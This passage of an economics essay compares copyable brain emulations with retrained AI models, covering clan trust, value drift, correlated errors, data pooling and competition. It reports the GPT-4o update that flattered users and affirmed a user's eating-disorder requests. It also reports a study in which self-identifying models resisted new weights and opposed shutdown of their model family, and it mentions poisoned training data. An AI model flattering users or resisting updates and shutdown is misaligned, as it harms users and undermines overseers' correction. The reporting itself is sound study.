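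The independent experiments support part of their argument. Yang and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both found that training a model on a new subject can seriously harm its performance on an old one. But mixed training and short refreshers avoided or repaired much of the damage, and models trained on several subjects together often benefited from the combination. These studies used only four or five subjects and models with about 4 billion weights, so they can't show whether the problem gets much worse with hundreds of jobs. DeepSeek's use of more than ten specialists suggests that a large model can combine the skills of at least that many. However, a company can more easily afford a major round of distillation for each new release than one every week.

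Even if broad models learn better, a firm may need separate ones to keep one client's records out of another client's model, or to update its lease model without retesting its trust model. Using expert parts inside one network only partly avoids such retesting. In Morrison and colleagues' experiment, replacing the code part changed the chat score by 1.9 points, so a developer who changes one part still has to test the others.

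## Trust, value drift and shared faults among copies

A firm that runs a thousand copies of one worker needs to know whether they will stay honest and whether they will all make the same mistakes. Copies of an emulated person would start with the same values but grow less alike over time. Copies of a retrained AI model stay more similar, but one bad update can change them all.

### Why ems would trust their clans

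All the em copies descended from one original human make up a clan. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people now trust their families, or even their identical twins. Twins share genes and a childhood, while an em and a copy made last year share every memory up to the copying. Hanson therefore expects clans to raise money, accept liability, bargain over wages, buy goods and engage in politics as groups. If an emulated accountant made a mistake on a client's van lease, her clan might compensate the client to protect the reputation that gets all its members hired.

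The drawback is nepotism. Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, so an accountant and her auditor could easily be copies of the same person. The auditor would then have a reason to overlook mistakes. Hanson thinks this would be a worse problem than family nepotism is today, and that ems would need strong policies to suppress it. He expects ems to rely less on professional experts, because clan loyalty could distort their judgement. He also expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities, with high lobbying costs.

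Clans are a historical precedent. In *Beware Extended Family*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes how they organised production, law, war and insurance in most farming societies. People trusted their own clan and felt little duty to treat outsiders fairly. Industry needed workers who would move to cities, change jobs and deal honestly with strangers, so industrial societies weakened clans.

In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that people already have ways to cooperate more closely than they do, but regularly give them up for flexibility and specialisation. A firm staffed by one clan might have few internal disputes, but it would have to fill every job from that clan even when an outsider would be better. He therefore expects em firms and cities to avoid relying too heavily on any one clan. The comparison with families is imperfect, since a family can't train its best member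 and copy her. But however well a clan trained its copies, they would all have the original person's temperament and weaknesses.

### Resetting copies to preserve their motives

Trust within a clan would weaken as its members diverged. Shulman describes groups of like-minded copies, which he calls superorganisms, that would prevent this because their members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The group examines copies of a saved state with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software before using that state as its template. Each working copy then accepts deletion before experience can change its loyalties.

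Most people would refuse such an arrangement, but the group needs only ems who would accept it. Some might care whether their memories and character survive, rather than whether any particular copy does. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Just over a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. He notes that the question was about someone's future self, not a sibling copy that already exists. Other ems might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death, if another copy would take up their commitments.

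Shulman thinks superorganisms could solve some hard problems of cooperation. Two hostile countries could have joint teams of copies from each side inspect their territory for banned weapons, then revert the inspectors to earlier saved versions so that they took no military secrets home. A government could use the same methods to staff an army and police force whose loyalty never wavered, which might make a dictatorship permanent.

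In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that an em's values may not be separable from the rest of its mind. Copies that adapt to different circumstances may also change their values, and finding and removing those changes could be expensive. He thinks property rights and contracts could achieve most of what Shulman wants from shared values. For example, an em could agree before copying that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

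But a contract doesn't remove the trade-off between stable motives and experience. If a firm resets its emulated accountants every evening, they won't slowly become too friendly with a client, but they also won't remember that the client hid income last year. If they run for ten years, they will know their clients well, but some may have become careless or corrupt. The firm can choose an interval in between. It can also retest an experienced accountant and save her as the new template, but then every new copy starts with any drift the tests missed.

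### Drift in one copy and drift in the whole line

Retraining lets a firm use short-lived copies of an AI and still accumulate experience in their shared weights. Any odd habits that a copy working as an accountant picks up end with its session, so copies drift apart very little. Successive versions of the model can still drift, since every update changes the starting point for all copies.

Suppose each of 1,000 emulated accountants independently has a 1% chance each year of becoming lenient with dishonest clients. Suppose also that an AI accountant gets one update a year, which has a 1% chance of making it lenient.

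| In one year | 1,000 ems | 1,000 AI copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that become lenient | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none does | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all do | Practically zero | 1% |

The averages are equal, so which firm is safer depends on how the accountants' mistakes combine. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, work through a case with two judgements, each wrong 20% of the time. If a job fails when either judgement is wrong, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% of the time with fully shared ones. If it fails only when both are wrong, the figures are 4% and 20%. Shared faults therefore do less harm than independent ones when two copies each prepare half of a tax return and any mistake spoils it, but more harm when one copy prepares the return and another checks it.

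Drift in a whole model line is also harder to notice. A lenient em stands out against 990 colleagues who still challenge suspicious claims, but if an update has made every AI accountant lenient, the current fleet has no stricter copy to compare them with. The developer needs an older version for comparison, preferably a much older one. If each update lowers the share of suspicious claims the model challenges by 0.1 percentage points, a test against the previous version will probably miss the change, but over 100 updates the share falls by ten points.

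### Why copies with the same weights still differ

Copies with the same weights can have different goals. A taxpayer and the tax authority could both use the same model, and each would instruct its copy to argue for a different outcome. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that an AI agent's goals come from its instructions and accumulated memories as well as from its training. Permissions matter too, since a copy that can send payments can do things a copy with read-only access can't. If a customer has fine-tuned its own version, the weights differ too.

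The effect of an assigned persona varies between models. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports on AI behaviour, describes a Mistral model whose behaviour changed drastically with the persona researchers gave it, and a Claude Haiku model whose behaviour barely changed.

Copies of an AI model don't automatically treat one another as the same individual, though Shulman's ems might. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open models that another deployment existed with the same weights, context, objective and preferences. The models called it "me" in fewer than 1% of answers. Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to, with no statements about what the model wants or should do. The versions that learned to identify with their weights called the other deployment "me" in 70% of answers.

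The weights-trained versions agreed to their own shutdown and replacement by an identical deployment in 74% of answers, compared with 47% for the original models. But they were also 45 percentage points more likely than the originals to reject a new set of weights. A fleet of such models would resist the updates through which copies pool their experience, even though it would accept the loss of a copy.

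Versions trained to identify with their whole model family suited pooling better. They accepted replacement by an identical deployment in 74% of answers and became less likely to reject new weights. However, they were 27 percentage points more likely to oppose ending the family altogether. The models made these choices in written scenarios, and a model with real control over its servers might act differently.

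Some evidence suggests that models cooperate best with their own copies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports on games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Most of the 16 models that played against one another cooperated at least as much with their own copies as with other models. Two copies with the same cooperative habits would cooperate well even without recognising each other, so this needn't be favouritism.

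These differences make it hard to decide which AI to hold responsible for harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine an agent that makes 17 copies of itself to fix a home internet connection, and ask whether the law should treat them as one agent or 18. They propose an "A-corp", a company with human owners and AI managers that can own property and be sued. They expect the managers to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because others might waste the company's money. Like Hanson's clan, an A-corp would be liable as a unit, but its members would share goals and might not share an ancestor.

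### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew is a well-documented case of drift in a whole line. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update went wrong. The company trained GPT-4o partly by reinforcement learning, using several scores for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. This was a form of pooling because reactions to many separate conversations helped shape one set of weights.

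The ratings were useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. The update also changed the use of memory and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been holding flattery in check, and its early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem.

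The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, cites a Bloomberg report in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and received them.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them specifically measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. The trial was very unlikely to expose the fault, because it relied on much the same kind of approval that had helped cause the fault. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

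The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for flattery before each release, treat personality and honesty problems as reasons to block a release, and offer some versions to volunteers first.

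Ems could have a similar problem. If an owner chose templates by client ratings, the most flattering accountant might become the template for the next thousand copies. The existing accountants would behave as before, though, and might complain about the new copies.

### How often copies are wrong together

Flattery spread through an update, but copies can also share blind spots from the model's original training. Beaumaster and Schrater measured such blind spots with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. They secretly assigned each player one of two conventions for using hints. Language models then read the opening rounds of 250 games and tried to infer each player's convention. The table covers players about whom the models had some evidence.

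| Three observers | One observer wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9.0% | 0.15% |
| Different Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% |

Opus 5.5 was wrong about a third as often as GPT-5.4-mini, but teams of three Opus copies failed together more than half as often as teams of three GPT-5.4-mini copies. When one copy of Opus misread a player, the other sampled copies made the same mistake 78% of the time. Three copies were equivalent to only 1.11 independent observers of the same accuracy. Asking Opus to reason for much longer barely changed this. Teams of different Claude models had less accurate members than teams of Opus copies but failed together slightly less often.

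Numerical estimates give a similar result. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that nobody could look up exactly. They averaged the answers of up to 30 copies of one model on a base-10 logarithmic scale. A team of 30 typically had an error only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's. If the copies' errors had been independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the truth, the reduction would have been at least 74%. When the copies debated, their answers agreed much more closely, but the shared error remained.

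A standard formula explains why more copies don't help. If any two copies' errors have a correlation of ρ, then *N* copies are worth about this many independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model, which makes 30 copies worth 1.10 independent ones. A thousand copies would also be worth 1.10. Even a low correlation limits the benefit of adding copies. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth only about ten independent ones.

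Using different models has limited benefits. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, answers from different models still had a correlation of 0.591. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6%, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

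The choice of models matters more than their number. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the writing of 38 models by testing how much one model's text helped a program compress another's. After correction for chance, the pairs with the least similar writing shared about half as many wrong answers as the most similar pairs. A firm could use such a test to choose a reviewer for its AI accountant, although the relationship was weak on some benchmarks.

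Shared faults also make insurance more expensive. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models how much capital a firm needs to cover its agents' losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. The figure is $153 each for 256 independent agents, whose large losses rarely coincide, and $782 each for 256 agents built on one base model. These figures are modelled, not observed. A clan that insured its own members would face the same difficulty. It could easily pay for one accountant's mistake, but a mistake the original person learned at college might bring claims against every member at once.

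### Whether em branches would be safer

Nobody has measured how alike em copies' errors would be, and the evidence from humans is only suggestive. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite research in which averaging one person's repeated estimates helped less than averaging different people's. New copies would probably be much like one person answering twice. Beaumaster and Schrater found, in a large forecasting project, that people who had taken the same training shared no more errors than people with different training. But forecasters who could see their teammates' predictions were wrong together 15% more often than forecasters on different teams. Branches of an em clan might therefore become more independent as they worked apart, and lose some of that independence if they all read the same experience store.

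Branches would limit the spread of new faults. If the lease specialists learned a wrong rule, the trust specialists wouldn't learn it unless someone passed it on, and a trust specialist might notice the mistake. But every branch would keep the faults the original em had before it was first copied. Branches would also make repair slow. In the earlier example, with ten lenient ems among a thousand, checking each em for two hours would take 2,000 hours, and the owner would then have to retrain or replace each of the ten.

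An AI developer can repair a shared fault everywhere at once, as OpenAI did within days. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a quick comparison with farming, where one disease can destroy a field of identical crops, doesn't show that it is bad for everyone to use the same algorithm. Unlike a farmer with a ruined crop, a developer who has kept last week's weights can restore them in a day. Going back also removes the good lessons in the update, but a developer who has kept the records can train on them again without the part that caused the fault.

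Staged release, in which a few copies get the new version first, limits the damage from faults that are found quickly. Suppose an update spoils one tax return in 100, and each of 1,000 copies prepares ten returns a day. The firm notices the fault after 20 complaints and needs two more days to investigate and restore the old version. If all the copies have the update, it spoils 20 returns before the firm notices and 200 more during those two days. If only 50 copies have it, it spoils 20 returns and then ten more. However, the firm takes four days to notice instead of a few hours, and the other 950 copies wait longer for any improvement.

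Staging doesn't help much with a fault that only an audit two years later would reveal, because few firms would hold back an update for that long. It also fails if the firm measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI's small trial did. Someone who poisoned training data could also give every copy a hidden fault. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that models from different companies can be exposed to the same poisoned data.

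Variety still helps protect against hidden faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three versions of a program, all written by AI agents, cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. A developer can get some of this protection by having a different model review the work, or by keeping two branches of its own model and comparing their answers. But the branches would have to learn from separate records, because a mistake in shared records could reach both. Each branch would then learn from only part of the fleet's experience.

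## Who gains from pooled experience when workers can be copied

If anyone can copy a worker, competition between the copies pushes wages down towards the cost of running one more. Hanson explained this in 1994 with the example of an emulated contract lawyer. She agrees to let an investor copy her if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The investor lends the copy the price of its hardware, and the copy repays the loan from its wages. Making another copy is profitable as long as lawyers earn more than a copy needs to live on and repay its loan, so copying continues until the wage falls to about the lowest that any capable emulated lawyer will accept. By then many other lawyers have lost their jobs, and a large share of all contract lawyers may be copies of one person. The argument requires only a few emulated people who are willing to be copied, but enough of them that they can't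 all agree to keep wages up.

In his book, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting em hardware and utilities once a thousand people have been scanned and a thousand useful tweaks exist. If those cost $2 an hour, few ems would earn more than about $8. Wages' share of world income would still rise, because there would be so many more workers.

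Most of the gain from cheap labour would go to customers and to the owners of other assets, such as land, factories and shares in the firms that lend to emulated people. Similarly, if several developers have equally good AI models, competition pushes the price of an AI accountant towards the cost of the computing it uses.

### An hour's work and a record of it

Pooling complicates this because an hour of a copy's work can have two products, the labour itself and a record that may improve every later copy. Suppose an hour of labour sells for *p* and costs *c* to run, and the record is worth *r* to the owner after the costs of judging it and training on it. The owner gains by running another copy as long as

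p + r > c

If an hour of a copy's work costs $10 to run and the record of it is worth $1, the owner can sell the hour for $9.50 and still gain 50 cents. If several firms can use their records equally well, competition pushes the price towards $9 and customers get the benefit. If only one firm can, it can charge just under $10, take its rivals' customers and keep almost the whole dollar.

An em's owner has less reason than an AI model's owner to sell below cost. Running a trainee at a loss may be worthwhile if she will later be the template for a thousand copies. But when a thousand copies are at work and only one will become the next template, the other 999 improve later copies only through what they write down.

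### Patel's automated firm

*What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical company in which one owner captures nearly all of this second product. Dwarkesh Patel's example is Google, with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing its 30,000 middle managers. A human chief executive depends on summaries filtered by other people, whereas the central model would learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision its copies handled, then send out new specialised copies.

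Patel expects data to be such a firm's main protection from rivals, since anyone could copy skilled labour. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or copy someone equally good, but it would still lack Tesla's driving software and the millions of hours of driving used to train it.

Patel expects these firms to be much larger than today's because copies could communicate so easily, but he doesn't think one firm will necessarily absorb the whole economy. A firm's internal plans can drift from what customers want, and market profits and losses test those plans more slowly but with less bias. He also points out that a central model would have all the information about the business, while shareholders would have no more than they do now. The gains from pooling might therefore go to whoever controls the model rather than to the firm's legal owners. Patel is only 25% confident in this picture.

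### Learning through deployment

In a June essay on AI timelines, Patel (2025) took the idea of a central model further. He argued that if an AI could learn on the job as people do and combine what all its copies learned, one model would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thought it might then become superintelligent quite quickly without better algorithms, and called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

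Some of the replies below the essay questioned whether deployment would matter so much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that progress might be slower if learning from few examples took a lot of computing. He also thought AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as the best people. A writer of the *AI 2027* scenario expected automated research to make on-the-job learning arrive sooner, and gave even odds of it by the end of 2028. If they are right, the company with the best research may gain more than the one with the most customers. Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, made a different objection to the essay. He argued that models could transform the economy without this kind of learning because people would build around the models' limitations.

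Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that deployment is important because, for most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no step-by-step record of anyone doing the work. Even a model that needed fewer examples would, in his view, have none to learn from. He doubts that simulation could supply them, because customers reveal their preferences only when they choose between real products. He acknowledges that his argument is weaker for coding, where the text is the work itself.

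If Reed is right, companies and governments that hold records of real work have more bargaining power than they realise. He also suggests that AI developers might take over whole industries, one at a time, to get the experience they can't buy.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) doubted that the first company to achieve on-the-job learning would leave its rivals behind. He predicted that early versions would be only partly successful, and that rivals would see roughly how they worked and soon copy them. He also expected diminishing returns. A company's first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. Earlier, supposedly self-reinforcing advantages, such as having more chatbot users, had done little to reduce competition.

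Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, later put more emphasis on the advantages of being ahead. The best model would attract more and harder work, and so would get more useful feedback. A company that delayed a release would miss out on experience from customers' use. Anthropic, for example, used its Mythos model internally from February and released it to the public in June, which would have meant losing four months of that experience. Customers would also find it harder to leave. A programmer can now start a project with one company's coding agent and finish it with another's, but replacing an agent that had spent several months learning a business would mean losing what it had learned, much like dismissing an experienced employee.

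### When a firm with less data can win

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, worked out when a lead in data protects a firm. In their basic model, two firms with the same running costs compete forever. In each period, all customers buy from whichever firm offers the better value for its price, and that firm's product then improves, up to some limit. Everyone knows in advance how much each firm could learn.

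A firm may sell below cost because this period's customers will make its product more valuable later. If the two products are equally good apart from what the firms have learned, the winner is the one with the higher value of

A = (1 − δ) × [f(0) + δf(1) + δ²f(2) + …]

Here *f(t)* is what learning adds to the product after *t* more periods of serving customers, and δ is the value today of a dollar received one period later. *A* is therefore an average of present and future value, weighted toward the near future.

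Suppose an established firm's learning adds $10 to the value of each tax return and can't add more. A new firm's learning adds nothing at first, but would add $3 more after each period of serving customers, up to $15. If a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today, *A* is 10 for the established firm and about 11.1 for the new one, so the new firm wins the market despite starting with no data. If a dollar next period is worth 80 cents today, the new firm's *A* is about 8.1 and the established firm keeps the market.

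In the first case, suppose each return costs either firm $30 to prepare. The established firm has nothing left to learn, so it won't go below $30. The new firm has to charge $20 at first to make up for its worse product:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added by learning | $0 | $3 | $6 | $9 | $12 | $15 |
| New firm's price | $20 | $23 | $26 | $29 | $32 | $35 |
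| Profit per return | −$10 | −$7 | −$4 | −$1 | $2 | $5 |

The new firm loses $22 per customer over the first four periods, earns $2 in the fifth, and then earns $5 a period indefinitely. Every improvement comes with an equal rise in price, so customers never do better than they would by paying the established firm $30. More generally, Hagiu and Wright find that the winner's further learning doesn't help customers, and can hurt them if the loser stops offering discounts to win them back. They expect customers would get some of the benefit under less extreme forms of competition.

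Forcing the leader to share its data can leave customers worse off. A new firm that expects to receive the data has less reason to sell below cost to collect its own, so the leader faces less pressure and can charge more until the sharing happens. This harms customers overall only when the new firm's basic product is good enough that it would otherwise have offered large discounts, but not good enough to win without the shared data.

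In the model, the same firm wins whether it pools learning across customers or uses each customer's data to improve only that customer's service, but it earns less in the second case. Those customers can see that they will become harder to win away, so the firm has to offer them better prices. An AI accountant would learn in both ways. A client who expects to stay with one firm would then want to choose the firm that other clients will choose, because its AI will improve faster from pooled data. Clients' expectations alone could therefore decide which firm wins, even if it isn't the better one.

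### Records that many firms could use

One firm can use a record without leaving less of it for others. If ten accounting firms each run 100 copies and keep their records to themselves, each model learns from 100 copies. If they share everything, each model can learn from all 1,000. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2019) modeled a whole economy to find out who should decide how much to share.

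In their model, every sale produces one unit of data, and a firm with more data gets more output from the same labour. Firms can also learn from one another's data. But when a firm shares its data, a rival is more likely to displace it, and its customers lose some privacy. In the main numerical example, doubling a firm's data directly raises its output by about 4%.

| Who decides | Share of data that other firms use | Welfare compared with the best outcome |
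|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms own the data | 13% | 92.5% |
| The law bans data sales | 0% | 39.6% |

Welfare here includes both consumption and privacy. Firms share too little data because they fear being displaced, and they also use all of their own customers' data, when the planner would let them use only 56%. When consumers own their data, the outcome is close to the best one, because they don't lose a business by selling it to several firms. Banning data sales does badly mainly because each firm then learns only from its own customers.

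Jones and Tonetti present these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate for any real economy. The benefit of consumer ownership also depends on people being able to sell their data easily. An accountant's working records are harder to sell because they may contain information about a client, the client's employees and the van dealer.

### Why the largest fleet need not run away

A larger fleet has more records, but how much this helps depends on how quickly errors fall as data accumulate. Suppose the error rate is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1. Ten times as much data would then cut the error rate by about 21%, and halving the error rate would take 1,024 times as much data.

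Jones and Tonetti estimated this exponent from image-recognition results published in 2015 and 2017, and cite a broader set of estimates from 2017 that also covers speech recognition and translation. Leaving out the minus signs, the values are:

| Exponent | Source | Cut in errors from ten times the data | Data needed to halve errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033 | Images, lowest | 7% | 1.3 billion times |
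| 0.082 | Images, average | 17% | 4,700 times |
| 0.143 | Images, highest | 28% | 130 times |
| 0.07 | Broader set, lowest | 15% | 20,000 times |
| 0.35 | Broader set, highest | 55% | 7 times |

These are old results from fixed datasets, and results may differ for records of work. In the phone-packing experiment described earlier, the failure rate was 13.3% with 16 robots and 1.7% with 96. If the amount of data is proportional to the number of robots, the exponent is about 1.2, far above any in the table. That figure is uncertain because the larger fleet's policy failed only twice in 120 trials. It also comes from one narrow task at an early stage of learning, where a lesson from one robot is likely to help all the others.

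In other kinds of work, records from one customer may help little with the next. Jones and Tonetti describe a study in which Amazon's sales forecasts improved with more weeks of data on a product, but not much with data on more products in the same category. A fleet of copies that prepares a million tax returns might likewise learn the tax rules thoroughly without learning much about how any one client keeps records.

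With the illustrative exponent of 0.1, even a large lead in data gives a firm only a small advantage. If a rival's copies make a mistake in 5% of tax returns, a leader with ten times the data makes one in about 4%. If each mistake costs the client $100, the rival can make up the difference by charging about $1 less per return. If both firms then collect 1,000 times as much data as before, their error rates fall to about 2.5% and 2%, and the leader's advantage shrinks to about 50 cents per return.

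The leader could still win every customer, as in Hagiu and Wright's model, but it couldn't charge much more than its rival. Its advantage would be much larger in work where one mistake costs a million dollars.

The same exponent can be used to estimate roughly what one more record is worth. Suppose a fleet has saved records of a million hours of work, will work another million hours before its next update, and makes mistakes that cost $2 per hour of work. Saving records of another 10,000 hours, or 1% more, would reduce the cost of mistakes by about 0.1%, or $2,000, so each extra hour recorded is worth about 20 cents. In a fleet ten times as large, it is still worth about 16 cents, because the model learns less from it but ten times as many copies benefit.

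Suppose the fleet does the same amount of work, with the same rate of mistakes, but its owner is allowed to keep records of only 10,000 hours of it. Adding 1% more records then means adding 100. If those 100 also save $2,000, each is worth $20, twice the $10 that an hour of work cost in the earlier example. A developer in that position could afford to do the work free for a customer who lets it keep the record. As more customers agree, the value of each new record falls, until it is too low to justify doing the work free.

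### Who controls the records

Patel expects developers to make such offers if models come to learn mainly from use. They may subsidise customers who allow training, especially on difficult and valuable work, much as Google gives away search. They may also withhold their best models from businesses that don't allow it.

Business customers have often kept their data out of training. In March 2023, OpenAI stopped training on customer data sent through its API unless the customer opted in. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats, but the change did not apply to business customers. A developer with many business customers may therefore have far fewer usable records than one would expect from its sales.

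The business may also lack the right to hand over the records. An accounting firm owes its client confidentiality, so it can't trade the client's secrets for a discount. It might remove the names and figures and share only the general rule about van leases, but the tax authority has already published that rule. The details a model would learn most from may be the ones that identify the client.

Laws on privacy, on where data may be stored and on what firms may use it for can also block large central collections, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) point out in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. Rules that let customers take their data elsewhere can help new firms compete.

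Some customers will want to keep what copies learn while working for them. Lockwood quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who wants every organisation to own the "learning loop" that encodes its institutional knowledge. Lockwood doubts that capitalism will distribute the gains so evenly. One obstacle for small businesses is cost. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when one set of weights produces more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A large company may have that much work for its own version, but one person with a private set of weights might need over 100 times as much computing for each answer. Adapters and experience stores avoid much of this cost because many customers can share the main weights. A store also gives customers more bargaining power than an adapter does, because they can still use it after switching to a different model.

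Even if a developer keeps all its records secret, a rival can buy thousands of its model's answers and train another model to imitate them, which passes on some of the pooled experience. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. A developer can forbid imitation in its contracts and look for suspicious accounts, but it may struggle to tell an imitator from a busy customer. The imitator learns only what the answers reveal, pays for each one and remains somewhat behind, but competition from it may still limit what the leader can charge.

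### Bargaining over an experienced em

What an em copy learns stays in that copy, so anyone who wants to profit from it must reach an agreement with the copy or whoever controls it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a model to show why this matters. A headquarters and two local managers first decide who will own assets such as a café and its ovens. Each then chooses how much effort to put into work such as learning local tastes, and finally they bargain over the profits.

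If a manager's knowledge can't be separated from her, it is better for her to own the café than for headquarters to own it. She would then still have the café if bargaining with headquarters failed, which gives her more reason to learn. Headquarters loses no incentive by not owning the café, because it couldn't use the café without what she knows.

Once AI can record that knowledge and transfer it, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

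λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of its uncoordinated value that she could get without headquarters. If she could get 20% alone, coordination has to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%. This supports Patel's expectation of large, centralised AI firms, provided that the firms can get the records.

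An em falls between these cases, because an owner can't extract her knowledge but can copy all of her. Suppose an emulated accountant threatens to leave unless she gets a third of her fees. Her employer could start a copy saved last night, but that copy would know what she is worth and probably make the same demand. The employer could instead start a fresh copy of the original template. In an earlier example, a new copy needed 40 hours to relearn what the old one knew about her clients. At $10 an hour, that is $400, plus the cost of any mistakes made in the meantime. This total limits how much extra she can demand for staying.

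Copies of one em can also undercut one another. Suppose training an em accountant costs $1 million and each hour of her work costs $10 to provide. If her clan sells a million hours at $11, it recovers the cost of training. If every copy is free to make more copies and compete for work, the price falls towards $10 and nobody recovers the cost of training. Hanson therefore suggests that some clans might decide centrally how many copies to make, and sell trained labour for well above the cost of running it. These clans would still have to compete with others that can train their own accountants.

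If the law allowed people to own ems, an owner could keep everything the ems earned above their running costs. Hanson thinks such slavery is possible, but that low em wages would remove most of the profit. An owner or a thief would gain much more from holding the only copy of an em with a rare skill. Hanson warns that if pirates steal one copy of an em, millions of copies of her might end up working as slaves, each with everything she had learned before the theft.
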